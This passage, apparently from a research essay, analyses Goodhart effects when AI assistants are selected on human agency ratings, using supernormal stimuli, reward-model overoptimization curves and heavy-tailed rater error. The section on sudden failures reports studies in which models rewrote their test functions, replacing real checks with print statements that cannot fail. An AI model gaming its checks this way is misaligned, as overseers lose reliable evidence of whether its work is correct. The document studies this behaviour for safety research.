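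Manheim and Garrabrant call this version *model insufficiency*. A single relation holds everywhere, but the learned model of it is too simple, and the part it omits matters little until selection moves into a region where that part is large. In their other version, a *change in regime*, the relation itself differs beyond some boundary. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Even a model that perfectly related the gauge's readings to damage in ordinary winds would be wrong in a storm.

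In their simplest model of a regime change, the goal equals the proxy plus one constant below the boundary and a different constant above it. If the second constant is much lower, the goal drops at the boundary and then climbs again as the proxy rises. Extremal Goodhart therefore doesn't have to make the highest agency ratings worthless. A rating that behaved like this would rank two assistants correctly if both were on the same side of the boundary, and could go badly wrong only when comparing assistants on opposite sides.

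### Exaggerated cues

Selection can exploit a cue beyond its familiar range only if raters keep responding to it there, as animals often do. Herring gull chicks get food by pecking at a parent's bill, which has a red spot near the tip. In 1950, Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a long, thin, red rod with three white stripes at the end than at a model of the parent's bill. Biologists call such an exaggerated trigger a *supernormal stimulus*. Because of this result, Hailman included an extremely long, thin bill among the models of various shapes he tested on another species in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*.

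The chicks' response is graded even among ordinary bills. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* used a dummy head and found that natural variation in the size of the spot strongly influenced how intensely chicks begged. Responding to the amount of red works well for a chick as long as the only red things of that shape are gulls' bills, but chicks also respond this way to a rod that provides no food.

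How far a response keeps rising depends on the kind of cue. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed experiments on how animals, including humans, respond to unfamiliar stimuli. When a new stimulus rearranges the same amount of stimulation, as when a light changes colour, the response usually peaks close to what is familiar. When the new stimulus is more intense, like a louder tone, the response often keeps rising, and some unfamiliar stimuli get a considerably stronger response than any familiar one. How often an assistant mentions its aim or tries again is similar to loudness, while the order of the steps in its plan is more like a rearrangement. If the analogy holds, raters should be easier to mislead with an assistant that mentions its aim more often than with one that has an unusual plan, though the evidence comes from much simpler stimuli.

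A related effect, *peak shift*, suggests why people might overshoot. After an animal learns that one stimulus brings a reward and a similar one does not, it often responds most strongly to a third stimulus that differs even more from the unrewarded one. Ghirlanda and Enquist find no difference in principle between this and the response to supernormal stimuli. Scientific American's *Extreme Function* uses peak shift to explain why a caricature of Richard Nixon, which exaggerates the ways his face differs from the average, can look more like Nixon than he does. The effect can be small. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, bumblebees responded about as much to the next stimulus along as to the rewarded one.

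*When time matters* summarizes the standard account, in which peak shift occurs only if the unrewarded stimuli all lie on one side of the rewarded one. If they lie on both sides, their effects should cancel and the response should stay centred. People who judge agency have met many things that both show and have less purpose than a person, such as stones and vending machines. They have met very few that showed more purpose than any person but turned out to have hardly any. Nearly all their counterexamples are therefore on the low side, which is the arrangement that produces a shift towards exaggeration. Showing raters some counterexamples from the high side might reduce the shift.

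Raters may not favor exaggerated signs of agency. *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization* distinguishes people who apply a linear rule, responding more strongly the more of a feature they see, from people who judge by similarity to a known example. A rater who judges assistants by their similarity to people might find an assistant that states its purpose in every sentence less convincing than one that mentions it twice. Selecting for that rater's scores would then filter out the exaggerated outputs.

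Animal responses also vary. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* played the begging calls of cuckoo chicks to barn swallows. The parents were expected to bring more food, but they did not, and the males brought less. In shell-dwelling fish, *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* found that preference most often kept rising up to the most exaggerated replica shells, which were three standard deviations above the average. Shells that extreme could still occur in nature, so the result does not show whether the fish would prefer a supernormal one. Similarly, a study that found agency ratings rising across the normal range of human talk would not show whether they keep rising beyond it.

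### An assistant more constant than any person

An assistant could express a stronger and more constant purpose than any human does. While copying the customer records, it might begin every message by saying how much it wants the copy to be complete. It might do this two hundred times a day for weeks and never sound bored or distracted.

People's talk about an aim is informative partly because it is hard to keep up without having that aim. A colleague who brings up a project five times a day probably works on it more than one who brings it up once a month. A rater who learned this pattern from colleagues and applied it linearly would give the assistant the highest possible score.

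The score may be right, since software doesn't get tired and an assistant could pursue one outcome more steadily than any colleague. It may also be badly wrong, because repeating a sentence takes a language model very little computation, and it could keep doing so whatever happens to the records. People with an aim talk about it differently when a password stops working, and they mostly stop mentioning it once the job is done. If the assistant says the same thing before, during and after an interruption, its constancy is evidence that it isn't taking in what happens to the copy. The feature that raised the rating would then be evidence against goal-directedness at the top of its range, despite being evidence for it everywhere else.

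Watching another 10,000 colleagues would give a more precise estimate of how talk relates to work between zero and five mentions a day. It would not show which account of the assistant is correct, because both imply the same relationship in that range and differ only at two hundred mentions a day.

Ordinary data can contain weak evidence about the extremes if a single smooth relation holds throughout, but not if the regime changes outside the ordinary range. In the answer-length example, the true curve bends slightly between 100 and 300 words. If individual quality scores scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, it would take about 1,800 answers, 600 at each of the three lengths, for the bend to reach two standard errors. Even if the analyst had correctly guessed the form of the curve, the best length could then still be anywhere from about 600 words upwards. A handful of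 2,000-word answers would be enough to show that the straight line was wrong.

A good enough prior could in principle make up for the missing data by assigning a reasonable probability to extreme constancy being a bad sign. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this would work under optimization, because optimization selects the outputs that the prior rates highest. They think human judgement would also fail under such pressure, and conclude that the problem would remain even for an AI system whose judgements about values matched a human's perfectly.

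A developer who can't test the extreme cases can select less strongly. Demski and Garrabrant describe *quantilization*, which picks at random from the top fraction *f* of a trusted set of outputs instead of taking the best one. Suppose raters overrate the outputs in that set by *c* points on average, counting underrated ones as zero. The expected overrating of the chosen output is then at most *c*/*f*, because in the worst case all the overrating falls within the top fraction. If *c* = 0.05 and *f* = 0.1, the limit is half a point.

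Best-of-n has a similar limit. It makes no output more than *n* times as likely as before, so the expected overrating is at most *nc*, or 0.8 points for the best of 16. For the best of 1,000 the limit is 50 points, which is no constraint on a ten-point scale. These limits hold whatever causes the errors, including mistakes that all raters share. They apply only to the set of outputs in which someone measured *c*, so they may not hold after training, which creates a new set.

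### Telling the two apart

The most direct test is to predict the top of the scale from the rest of it. In the example with a fraction of 0.75, a tester could fit the line to assistants rated 7 or below and predict that those rated 9 will have an average goal-directedness of 8. Goal-directedness has a variance of 0.75 among assistants with the same rating, so the average for 30 of them has a standard error of about 0.16. An average of 7.9 would fit the constant discount, and an average of 4 would rule it out. The individual results would also help. If some of the 30 are close to 8 and the others close to 1, the highest ratings probably mix two kinds of assistant, as one would expect after a change in regime.

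Adding raters is cheaper but less decisive. If the raters' errors are independent, averaging four ratings cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.25 and raises the fraction from 0.75 to 0.92 at every score level. Averaging does not remove errors the raters share, but these need not be confined to the top scores. For example, a shared liking for polite wording could distort the whole scale. If adding raters brings no improvement, the result therefore doesn't show where on the scale the error matters.

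If average goal-directedness falls as *n* rises in best-of-n sampling, the formula's assumptions do not hold. Gao and colleagues reason this way about declines in their own experiments, and leave open whether the cause is another kind of Goodhart effect or noise with a different distribution. A continued rise is inconclusive, because a defect at the highest ratings may not show under weak optimization. Demski and Garrabrant expect the four kinds of Goodhart effect to appear in roughly this order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial.

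The remedies also differ. Suppose the tester takes fifty highly rated assistants that failed the password test and adds them to the examples from which raters learn. If the raters had been extrapolating, their top ratings should improve. If the errors were independent noise at every level, the new examples will barely help, and the developer needs better cues or more ratings for each assistant.

Some errors have the mechanism of regressional Goodhart but the pattern of extremal Goodhart. Suppose we measure goal-directedness in standard deviations from the average, and raters judge 99 in 100 assistants carefully, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. For the remaining one, they open the wrong log, and the error has a standard deviation of 5. These slips are equally likely whatever the assistant's goal-directedness, so the error is independent of the target.

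| Rating | Share of these ratings that come from slips | Expected goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1% | 1.58 |
| 3 | 6% | 2.25 |
| 4 | 49% | 1.69 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.31 |

This is regressional Goodhart in its mechanism, since selection picks up independent noise and neither the raters nor the assistants change at the top. But the pattern is what people expect from extremal Goodhart, with a nearly constant discount over most of the range and a reversal among the top 0.4% of outputs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are, which neither definition includes. A second rating would be enough to expose the problem here, because assistants that got a 5 from the first rater would average about 0.3 from the next. The assistant that constantly talks about its purpose, however, might well get top marks from both.

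## What overoptimization curves show

An overoptimization curve plots the true quality of a system's outputs against how hard someone has optimized a proxy for that quality. Researchers have measured these curves for reward models, where they can observe both the proxy and a stand-in for true quality. The curve's shape is evidence about whether the proxy loses information gradually or only at the highest scores. Gao and colleagues measured the first extensive set in 2022, and much of the later work builds on theirs.

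### A reward model in place of people

Measuring such a curve takes many human judgements at every level of optimization, which Gao and colleagues considered too expensive. They replaced the people with a "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on human choices in an earlier project, and treated its scores as the truth.

They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score of its answers. As they optimized harder, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

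The proxies correspond to *R*, the reward model that imitates the people rating agency, and the gold model corresponds to *M*, the raters. Nothing in the experiment corresponds to *G*, the property the raters are trying to judge.

### The two formulas

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas describe the gold score. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and set the original model's average gold score to zero. Then:

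best-of-n: gold score = *d*(*a* − *b d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

They fitted the positive numbers *a* and *b* separately for each method, and *b* also depends on the reward model.

The square root is a natural scale for best-of-n. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the best of *n* draws averages about 1.3*d* standard deviations above the mean (1.28*d* for *n* = 2 and 1.33*d* for *n* = 1,000). If gold scores have a variance of 1 and are jointly normal with proxy scores, with a correlation of 0.75, the winner's average gold score rises by about 1 for each unit of *d*, so *a* is about 1 and *b* is 0. A positive *b* means that the gold score falls increasingly far below this straight line as *d* grows.

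The best-of-n curve has slope *a* − 2*bd*, so it peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where the gold score is *a*²/(4*b*). The reinforcement learning curve has slope *a* − *b* − *b* log *d*, so it peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1), where the gold score is *b* times *d*.

For example, if *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = 2.5, where the gold score is 1.25. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or roughly *n* = 1,400. The score then declines slowly. It is still 1.16 at *n* = 60,000 and returns to zero at about 200 billion draws.

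Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then sampled up to *n* = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the formula predicted the new results well. This is good evidence against a large hidden defect between the top thousandth of answers and roughly the top sixty-thousandth, because such a defect would have pulled the gold score below the prediction. They similarly extrapolated the reinforcement learning formula, but they had already seen the later data when they chose it.

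### What the formula implies about each score level

One can work backwards from the best-of-n formula to a calibration curve. Let *z* be the number of standard deviations by which a proxy score exceeds the mean, again assuming that proxy scores are normal. For *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the curve

average gold score = 0.11 + 0.71*z* − 0.11*z*²

gives the same best-of-n results as the formula to within 0.04 for every *n* up to 60,000.

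| Proxy score | Gold score gained per extra standard deviation of proxy score |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.71 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 0.49 |
| 2 above | 0.27 |
| 3 above | 0.05 |

Here the proxy becomes steadily less informative as the score rises. By the 98th percentile it has lost more than 60% of the information it had in the middle of the range, although a higher score is still a better sign than a lower one. The calibration curve turns down only in about the top 0.06% of answers. If the breakdown were uniform, the right-hand column would have the same number in every row, and if it were concentrated in the tail, the column would stay nearly constant and then drop sharply. Other positive values of *a* and *b* change the numbers, but the decline remains steady.

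However, the formula describes an average over many prompts, which can be smooth even if the proxy fails abruptly on each one. Suppose that prompts fall into four equal groups, in which the top 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of answers respectively are worthless, and that the proxy is perfect below those points. The average target is then 0.73 at *n* = 10, 0.56 at *n* = 100, 0.32 at *n* = 1,000 and 0.09 at *n* = 10,000, so it falls fairly steadily with each tenfold increase in *n*.

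Gao and colleagues note that gold scores for individual questions follow the trend less cleanly than the averages. One of their examples is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55. One such sequence is too noisy to show whether scores drop suddenly. To find out, a researcher would need many answers to each question at each rank, and would have to examine each question separately before averaging.

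### What causes the decline

Gao and colleagues interpret the two terms of their formulas using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. Proxy scores rise roughly in proportion to *d*, and the researchers attribute the difference between that slope and *a* to regressional Goodhart. They attribute the *b* term mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Larger reward models have a smaller *b*, which the researchers interpret as better robustness to unfamiliar answers.

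Regressional Goodhart cannot explain the decline if gold scores are normally distributed and the error is independent and normal. The gold curve would then rise by a constant fraction of any rise in the proxy curve, so it couldn't fall while the proxy curve rises.

Yet the decline only shows that at least one of these assumptions is false. The earlier example, in which raters open the wrong log for 1 assistant in 100, breaks only the assumption of normal errors. Average goal-directedness under best-of-*n* still reaches about 1.7 at *n* = 100 and then falls to about a third of that at *n* = 1,000, even though nobody extrapolates to unfamiliar outputs. Errors that depend on the target could also cause a decline. A good fit to *d*(*a* − *bd*) therefore can't identify the cause, because no term in the formula represents whether answers were unfamiliar to the reward model.

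The *a* term is also ambiguous, because Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look like regressional Goodhart in their data. For example, if informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and optimization then adds length without adding information.

For reinforcement learning, the split between the *a* and *b* terms also depends on the unit used to measure KL divergence. Below 1 nat, log *d* is negative, so the *b* term raises the gold score. At 1 nat the *b* term is zero, so *a* equals the gold score at that point. Measuring in bits would move that point and change the ratio of *a* to *b* without any change in the data. We therefore can't use the ratio to determine how much of the loss is regressional. Gao and colleagues also warn that the formula probably fails near the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite.

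Their formula does lead to a useful prediction about fresh feedback. Suppose a developer divides training into *k* equal rounds and fits a new reward model to new comparisons before each one. If *a* and *b* stay the same and the distances *d* add up, each round contributes (*d*/*k*)(*a* − *b* log(*d*/*k*)), and the total is

*d*(*a* − *b* log *d* + *b* log *k*)

Repeated feedback therefore adds *bd* log *k*, does not change the *a* term, and moves the peak to *k* times its single-round distance. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, a single round peaks at *d* = 4.5, or about 20 nats. Four rounds would peak at *d* = 18, or about 320 nats. Gao and colleagues did not test this and expect it to hold only up to some number of rounds.

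This fits the idea that the *b* term comes from unfamiliar answers, since new comparisons make those answers familiar. But new comparisons help only if the people making them judge the new answers correctly. In Gao and colleagues' set-up, the judgments are always correct because the gold model defines correctness.

### The same hump in other methods

Later experiments found similar curves without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of the penalty for drifting from the original model.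 GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Many of the models allowed the largest KL divergence reached their highest win rate after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost immediately, while the largest model's hardly fell when it was trained with IPO. Correcting for answer length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so the models were exploiting more than length.

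Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in *d*, the shape of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The two shapes differ most beyond the peak. The best-of-n formula returns to the starting level at twice the peak's *d*, and the reinforcement learning formula at about 2.7 times. An analyst who can't tell from data near the peak which formula is right has little basis for predicting how fast quality will fall further out.

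Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to training data that cover only a few of the possible answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison that prefers A to B and another that prefers B to A. DPO's training objective then only requires the model to treat A and B alike. The model can do this by giving A and B half the probability each, or by giving nearly all of it to C, which nobody has rated. In a toy problem, all three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to answers outside the data. This mechanism can cause extremal Goodhart even if the raters make no mistakes about the answers they see.

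Many different defects should also produce a single hump. Khalaf and colleagues list four patterns that can occur as best-of-n pressure increases, in which the true value rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They claim that the true value changes direction at most once, but their proof fails because it applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with *n*. The claim still holds if the calibration curve itself changes direction at most once.

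They also ran best-of-n with proxies trained on a reward model's choices, using 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, and reversed a quarter of the training labels in some runs. With some proxies, the true reward rose and then fell as *n* increased, but where a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best policy was not to select at all. A fall from the start, rather than after a rise, suggests that the proxy was already misleading over much of its range. This distinction is useful for agency ratings because a developer can check it with a small *n*.

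### What more comparisons can achieve

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons performed better, but they had no simple formula for the improvement. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the models were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same data made no difference to the gold score, while using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a formula for the amount of data. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction *p* of the answers is relevant to any given prompt. A developer has *M* comparisons and a divergence budget *K*, the largest KL divergence from the original model that they will accept. The average gain over the original model is then at most

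σ √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

The limit from *K* arises because a model that stays close to its starting distribution can't concentrate on the few best answers. The limit from *M* arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, about 2*pM* of them relevant to the prompt, and provide no information about answers outside the comparisons. The highest of *N* normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log *N*) above the mean, so even a perfect ranking of the relevant answers couldn't gain more than that. Aouad and colleagues also show that well-chosen comparisons can come within a constant factor of the limit.

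Suppose σ = 1 and *p* = 0.001. The data limit is 2.9 with 30,000 comparisons and 3.6 with 300,000, so ten times as much data raises the limit by about a quarter. With 300,000 comparisons, raising the divergence budget above about 6.4 nats would not help.

This model predicts a plateau where Gao and colleagues observed a decline, because the two use different proxies. Aouad and colleagues use the expected true reward given all the comparisons, which is the kind of corrected score that shrinkage produces. Answers without data get the average score, so they never look exceptional, and selecting for a higher score can't hurt on average. Selecting for a trained reward model's score can lower the true reward, because the model may give an extreme score to an answer unlike anything in its data. The decline in real curves partly reflects how far the trained model's scores depart from the expected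 true reward.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of the raters. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any *n*. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for √*M* and 57% for *M*.

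The evidence for this exact formula is weaker than it looks from those figures. Log *M* without the square root explained 99.0%, because the two are almost linearly related over this range. When Aouad and colleagues added noise so that about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's preference, the fits dropped to around 95% and log *M* did slightly better for the smallest proxy. Their statistical tests do favour the square root for the larger proxies with clean labels. These experiments also vary only the amount of data and take the best *n* each time, so they test the role of *M* much more directly than that of *K*.

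The slow growth is well supported, though. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log *M*) by only 40%. When a developer trains a reward model on agency ratings, each additional batch of ratings should help less than the last, even if the raters are never wrong.

### Sudden failures

Some proxies fail abruptly. Gao and colleagues report that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found phase transitions, or abrupt changes in behaviour, in some of the varied reinforcement learning environments they studied. Gao and colleagues also warned that their smooth trends might not hold once models became capable enough to actively manipulate the proxy, which they thought the models of 2022 could not do.

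By 2026, fairly small models could at least interfere with their own scoring when researchers left them a way to do it. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on programming problems. The models could raise their reward by solving the problem or by rewriting the function that tested the solution, though nobody told them to rewrite it.

Training went through three phases. For about the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests but kept real checks in them, and their solutions failed those checks. Between steps 10 and 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. After that they went back to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with print statements that could never fail, and this soon became their most common behavior. Wu and Tang saw the same pattern in all five runs of each model.

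A check at step 20 would have shown cheating in decline, but the models later returned to it. They suspected this happened because honest solutions earned too little reward. To test this, they first gave the models easier problems. The model that was better at solving them never went back to cheating, while the other still did. They then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update. The lower the limit, the sooner cheating returned. So the flaw in the scoring was there from the start, but how much damage it did depended on how easily the model could earn the reward honestly.

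*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied when cheating begins in 325 training runs, also on programming problems. It defines the onset as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploit a loophole. How often a model cheated before training did not determine the onset. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem all changed it, and it also differed between runs with identical settings. Five runs of one training recipe predicted the median onset in five more runs with an average error of 24%.

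In Deng and colleagues' experiments, cheating tended to take hold earlier with more attempts per problem, probably because a rare exploit was more likely to turn up and earn reward. Starting with easy problems also made it take hold earlier. They built a simulator from runs of a smaller model and used it to choose between problem orders. Cheating took hold about twice as late with the orders they selected as with the comparison orders.

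Cheating can appear abruptly even when its cause is steady. Suppose 1 attempt in 1,000 involves cheating at first, and training doubles the odds of cheating every five steps. Cheating then makes up 1.6% of attempts after 20 steps, 11% after 35, 51% after 50 and 89% after 65. The odds grow at a constant rate, but the percentage stays close to zero for the first 20 steps and then rises quickly until most attempts involve cheating. The simulator works on this principle, since it tracks how each update shifts the log-odds of solving and cheating.

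A sudden failure in training also doesn't mean that best-of-n would have revealed a problem. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, an attempt that exploits the loophole can earn the same reward as a correct one. Suppose that before training, 5% of attempts are correct and 1% cheat successfully. Best-of-n with ties broken at random would pick a correct attempt 83% of the time once *n* is large, and increasing *n* further would never lower that. Training can still make cheats the majority of top-scoring attempts, even if the scores rank attempts as they did before, because it changes how often the model makes each kind of attempt.

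The smooth and sudden curves probably differ because some flaws apply more widely than others. A learned reward model may have a different weakness on every prompt, and the average of many separate failures is smooth. Rewriting the tests works on every problem, and Deng and colleagues found that rewarding a cheat on one problem can make cheating more likely on others, so the cheat can become common on all of them at about the same time. The choice of plotted quantity alone doesn't explain the difference. Without a penalty, KL divergence in Gao and colleagues' experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the steps and a curve plotted against either would have a similar shape.

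Agency ratings could lose their validity gradually or at the extremes. If an assistant can impress raters on every task with one sentence about wanting to finish, it resembles a shared loophole. If each task requires a different convincing plan or explanation, the failures would be scattered, and the average would probably decline smoothly.

### From reward models to agency ratings

The curves measure different errors, depending on what researchers optimized and how they checked the result.

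| Experiment | What they optimized | What they checked it against | Error measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Learned reward model | Larger reward model | Reward-model error, with a model in place of raters |
| Khalaf and colleagues, trained proxies | Learned reward model | Reward model trained on human preferences | The same |
| Aouad and colleagues | Learned reward model | Larger reward model | The same |
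| Rafailov and colleagues | Fit to people's choices between summaries | GPT-4's judgement | Error in learning from choices, mixed with GPT-4's differences from people |
| Deng and colleagues; Wu and Tang | Score from a program's tests | Tests the model could not change | Error in the scoring itself |

None of these experiments used people to judge the optimized outputs. Rafailov and colleagues mention user studies of overoptimization from the AlpacaFarm project. Such studies show whether a gold model is a fair substitute for people. Gao and colleagues were unsure about this, partly because reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble human raters. But even a curve based on human judgements measures only reward-model error, because it is plotted on the assumption that those judgements are correct.

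Gao and colleagues say their experiments leave out the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, and they call this their main limitation. Their example is a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their riddle is another example. The gold model scored the pothole answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so the experiment treats the pothole as the better answer and would count a proxy that scored it higher as accurate.

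For agency ratings, the gap between human ratings and actual agency, which these curves don't measure, could matter under much less optimization than the error they do measure. As an example, we can treat the earlier best-of-n curve, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, as the average human agency rating of the selected assistants, on a scale where an unselected assistant averages 0. The rating peaks at 1.25 near *n* = 1,400. We can also assume that goal-directedness rises with the rating up to 1 and then falls, because beyond that point assistants impress raters mainly by talking about their purpose. If we treat every winner as having the average rating, goal-directedness peaks at about *n* = 17, where the rating reaches 1. From there to *n* = 1,400, the selected assistants would get higher ratings while becoming less goal-directed. A study that used human ratings as its gold standard would report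 steady improvement over that whole range.

The programming experiments are closer to agency ratings in one respect, because they compare a score with a property that someone can establish independently, just as a password test can establish whether an assistant really pursues its task. They show that optimization can exploit a faulty scorer even when the model trains directly on its scores, without a reward model. But the researchers deliberately left a loophole in the tests. Human raters respond to many cues at once, change their minds and may notice a trick when they see it often, so we can't infer from the timing of these failures when human ratings would fail.

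A direct test would need two curves from the same selected assistants. A researcher could train a reward model on human ratings of agency and use it to select the best of *n* assistants, with *n* = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. People would then rate the selected assistants, and the researcher would withdraw the assistants' passwords halfway through a job to see how they respond. The curve of human ratings would show how far selection can go before the reward model's scores diverge from those ratings. The curve of responses to the lost passwords would show whether the raters had judged the assistants' agency correctly.

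## What the tail of the error decides

An assistant may get a very high agency rating because it is unusually goal-directed or because the rater made an unusually large mistake. If the rater's error is independent of the assistant's goal-directedness, the more likely explanation depends on how quickly larger errors and higher levels of goal-directedness become rare.

Suppose a rating of 8 is the sum of a target and an error that both average zero. If both are normally distributed with variance 1, an even split into 4 and 4 is about 9 million times as likely as a target of 0 and an error of 8. If the probability density of each falls off like e^(−*x*), every split between 0 and 8 is equally likely. If it falls off like 1/(1 + *x*)^4, a split into 8 and 0 is about 60 times as likely as the even split, so an extreme rating usually comes mostly from either the target or the error. If only the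 error's density falls off this slowly, an extreme rating nearly always comes mostly from the error.

### Light, heavy and subexponential tails

The *tail* of a distribution is the probability of exceeding *x* when *x* is large. In a light-tailed distribution, this probability shrinks at least as fast as some exponential. In a heavy-tailed one, it shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the heavy-tailed condition as e^(*tx*) P(*X* > *x*) → ∞ for every *t* > 0.

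The normal distribution is light-tailed, and so is the Laplace distribution (two exponentials back to back), though it is a borderline case. Student's *t* looks like a normal curve in the middle but has heavy tails, which get heavier as the *degrees of freedom* decrease. The table gives the chance of an error above a certain size when all three distributions have a standard deviation of 1.

| Error above | Normal | Laplace | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom |
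|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 140 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 620 |
| 10 | less than 1 in 10^23 | 1 in 2.8 million | 1 in 4,800 |

At three standard deviations, the Laplace and Student-t columns are the same. At ten, they differ by a factor of nearly 600.

*Subexponential* distributions are a slightly narrower class of heavy-tailed distributions. A distribution is subexponential if the sum of two independent draws exceeds a large *x* about twice as often as a single draw does, because the sum is large when one of the two draws is. Examples include the log-normal distribution and power laws such as Student's *t*. By contrast, the sum of two exponential errors with a mean of 1 exceeds 10 eleven times as often as a single error does, because two moderately large draws often add up to more than 10.

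### Three limits for a bounded target

Suppose that half of all assistants finish their job after losing a password (target 1) and half do not (target 0). Each rating is the target plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. At each rating, the share of assistants that finish the job is as follows.

| Rating | Normal error | Laplace error | Student-t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
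| 1 | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 82% | 80% | 86% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 80% | 60% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 80% | 55% |

An assistant that finishes needs an error of 9 to be rated 10, and one that stops needs an error of 10. With normal error, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10. With Laplace error, it is about 4 times as likely, and this ratio is the same at every high rating. With Student-t error, it is only 1.5 times as likely, and the ratio approaches 1 as ratings rise, so extremely high ratings give almost no evidence of whether the assistant finishes or stops.

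Gui and colleagues prove a general version for any target with a limited range. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls, per extra unit of error, when the error is very large. At extreme ratings,

average target → E[*G* e^(λ*G*)] / E[e^(λ*G*)]

As selection gets stronger, the average target value approaches the average over all outputs reweighted by e^(λ*G*), where *G* is the target value and λ is the exponential decay rate of the error's tail. For normal error, λ is infinite, and the average approaches the highest possible target value. For Laplace error, λ is positive and finite, and the average levels off between the unselected mean and the maximum. For Student-t, log-normal and other heavy-tailed errors, λ is zero, and the average returns to the unselected mean.

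The three cases also differ in speed. With normal error and a target spread evenly up to its maximum, the remaining gap to that maximum shrinks roughly like 1/√(log *n*) under best-of-*n*, so halving the gap left at 100 draws takes 100 million draws. With Student-t error, the advantage over random choice eventually shrinks like *n*^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. Halving that advantage then takes eight times as many draws at ν = 3 and about a billion times as many at ν = 30.

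Independent error with a heavy tail can erase all the gain from selection, but it can't make selection worse than random choice. A more goal-directed assistant is at least as likely to score above any given threshold as a less goal-directed one, because their errors come from the same distribution. The average goal-directedness of the selected assistants is therefore never below the average for all assistants.

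With Laplace or heavy-tailed error, ratings therefore lose validity mainly at the extremes, even though the error is independent at every level. Above some rating, an extra point is either uninformative about agency or slight evidence against it.

### Rankings that reverse at the top

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already found the plateau for a target spread evenly between 0 and 1, with exponential error. If the error averages 0.2, for example, the average target among the selected cases reaches 0.81 when only the top 20% are selected, and stricter selection does not change it.

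Heavy-tailed errors can also make the highest ratings rank outputs backwards. If the density of the error falls off like *x*^(−4), errors of at least *x* average 1.5*x*, so the average excess over a threshold grows with the threshold. Among outputs rated 3 or more, those with a target of 1 must have errors of at least 2. These errors average 3, so the ratings average 4. Outputs with a target of 0 must have errors of at least 3, so their errors and ratings both average 4.5. The less goal-directed outputs therefore have higher ratings on average.

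In their calculations, the correlation within the selected group can fall to about −0.5. It then rises back towards zero as selection gets stricter and the average target value returns to the unselected mean.

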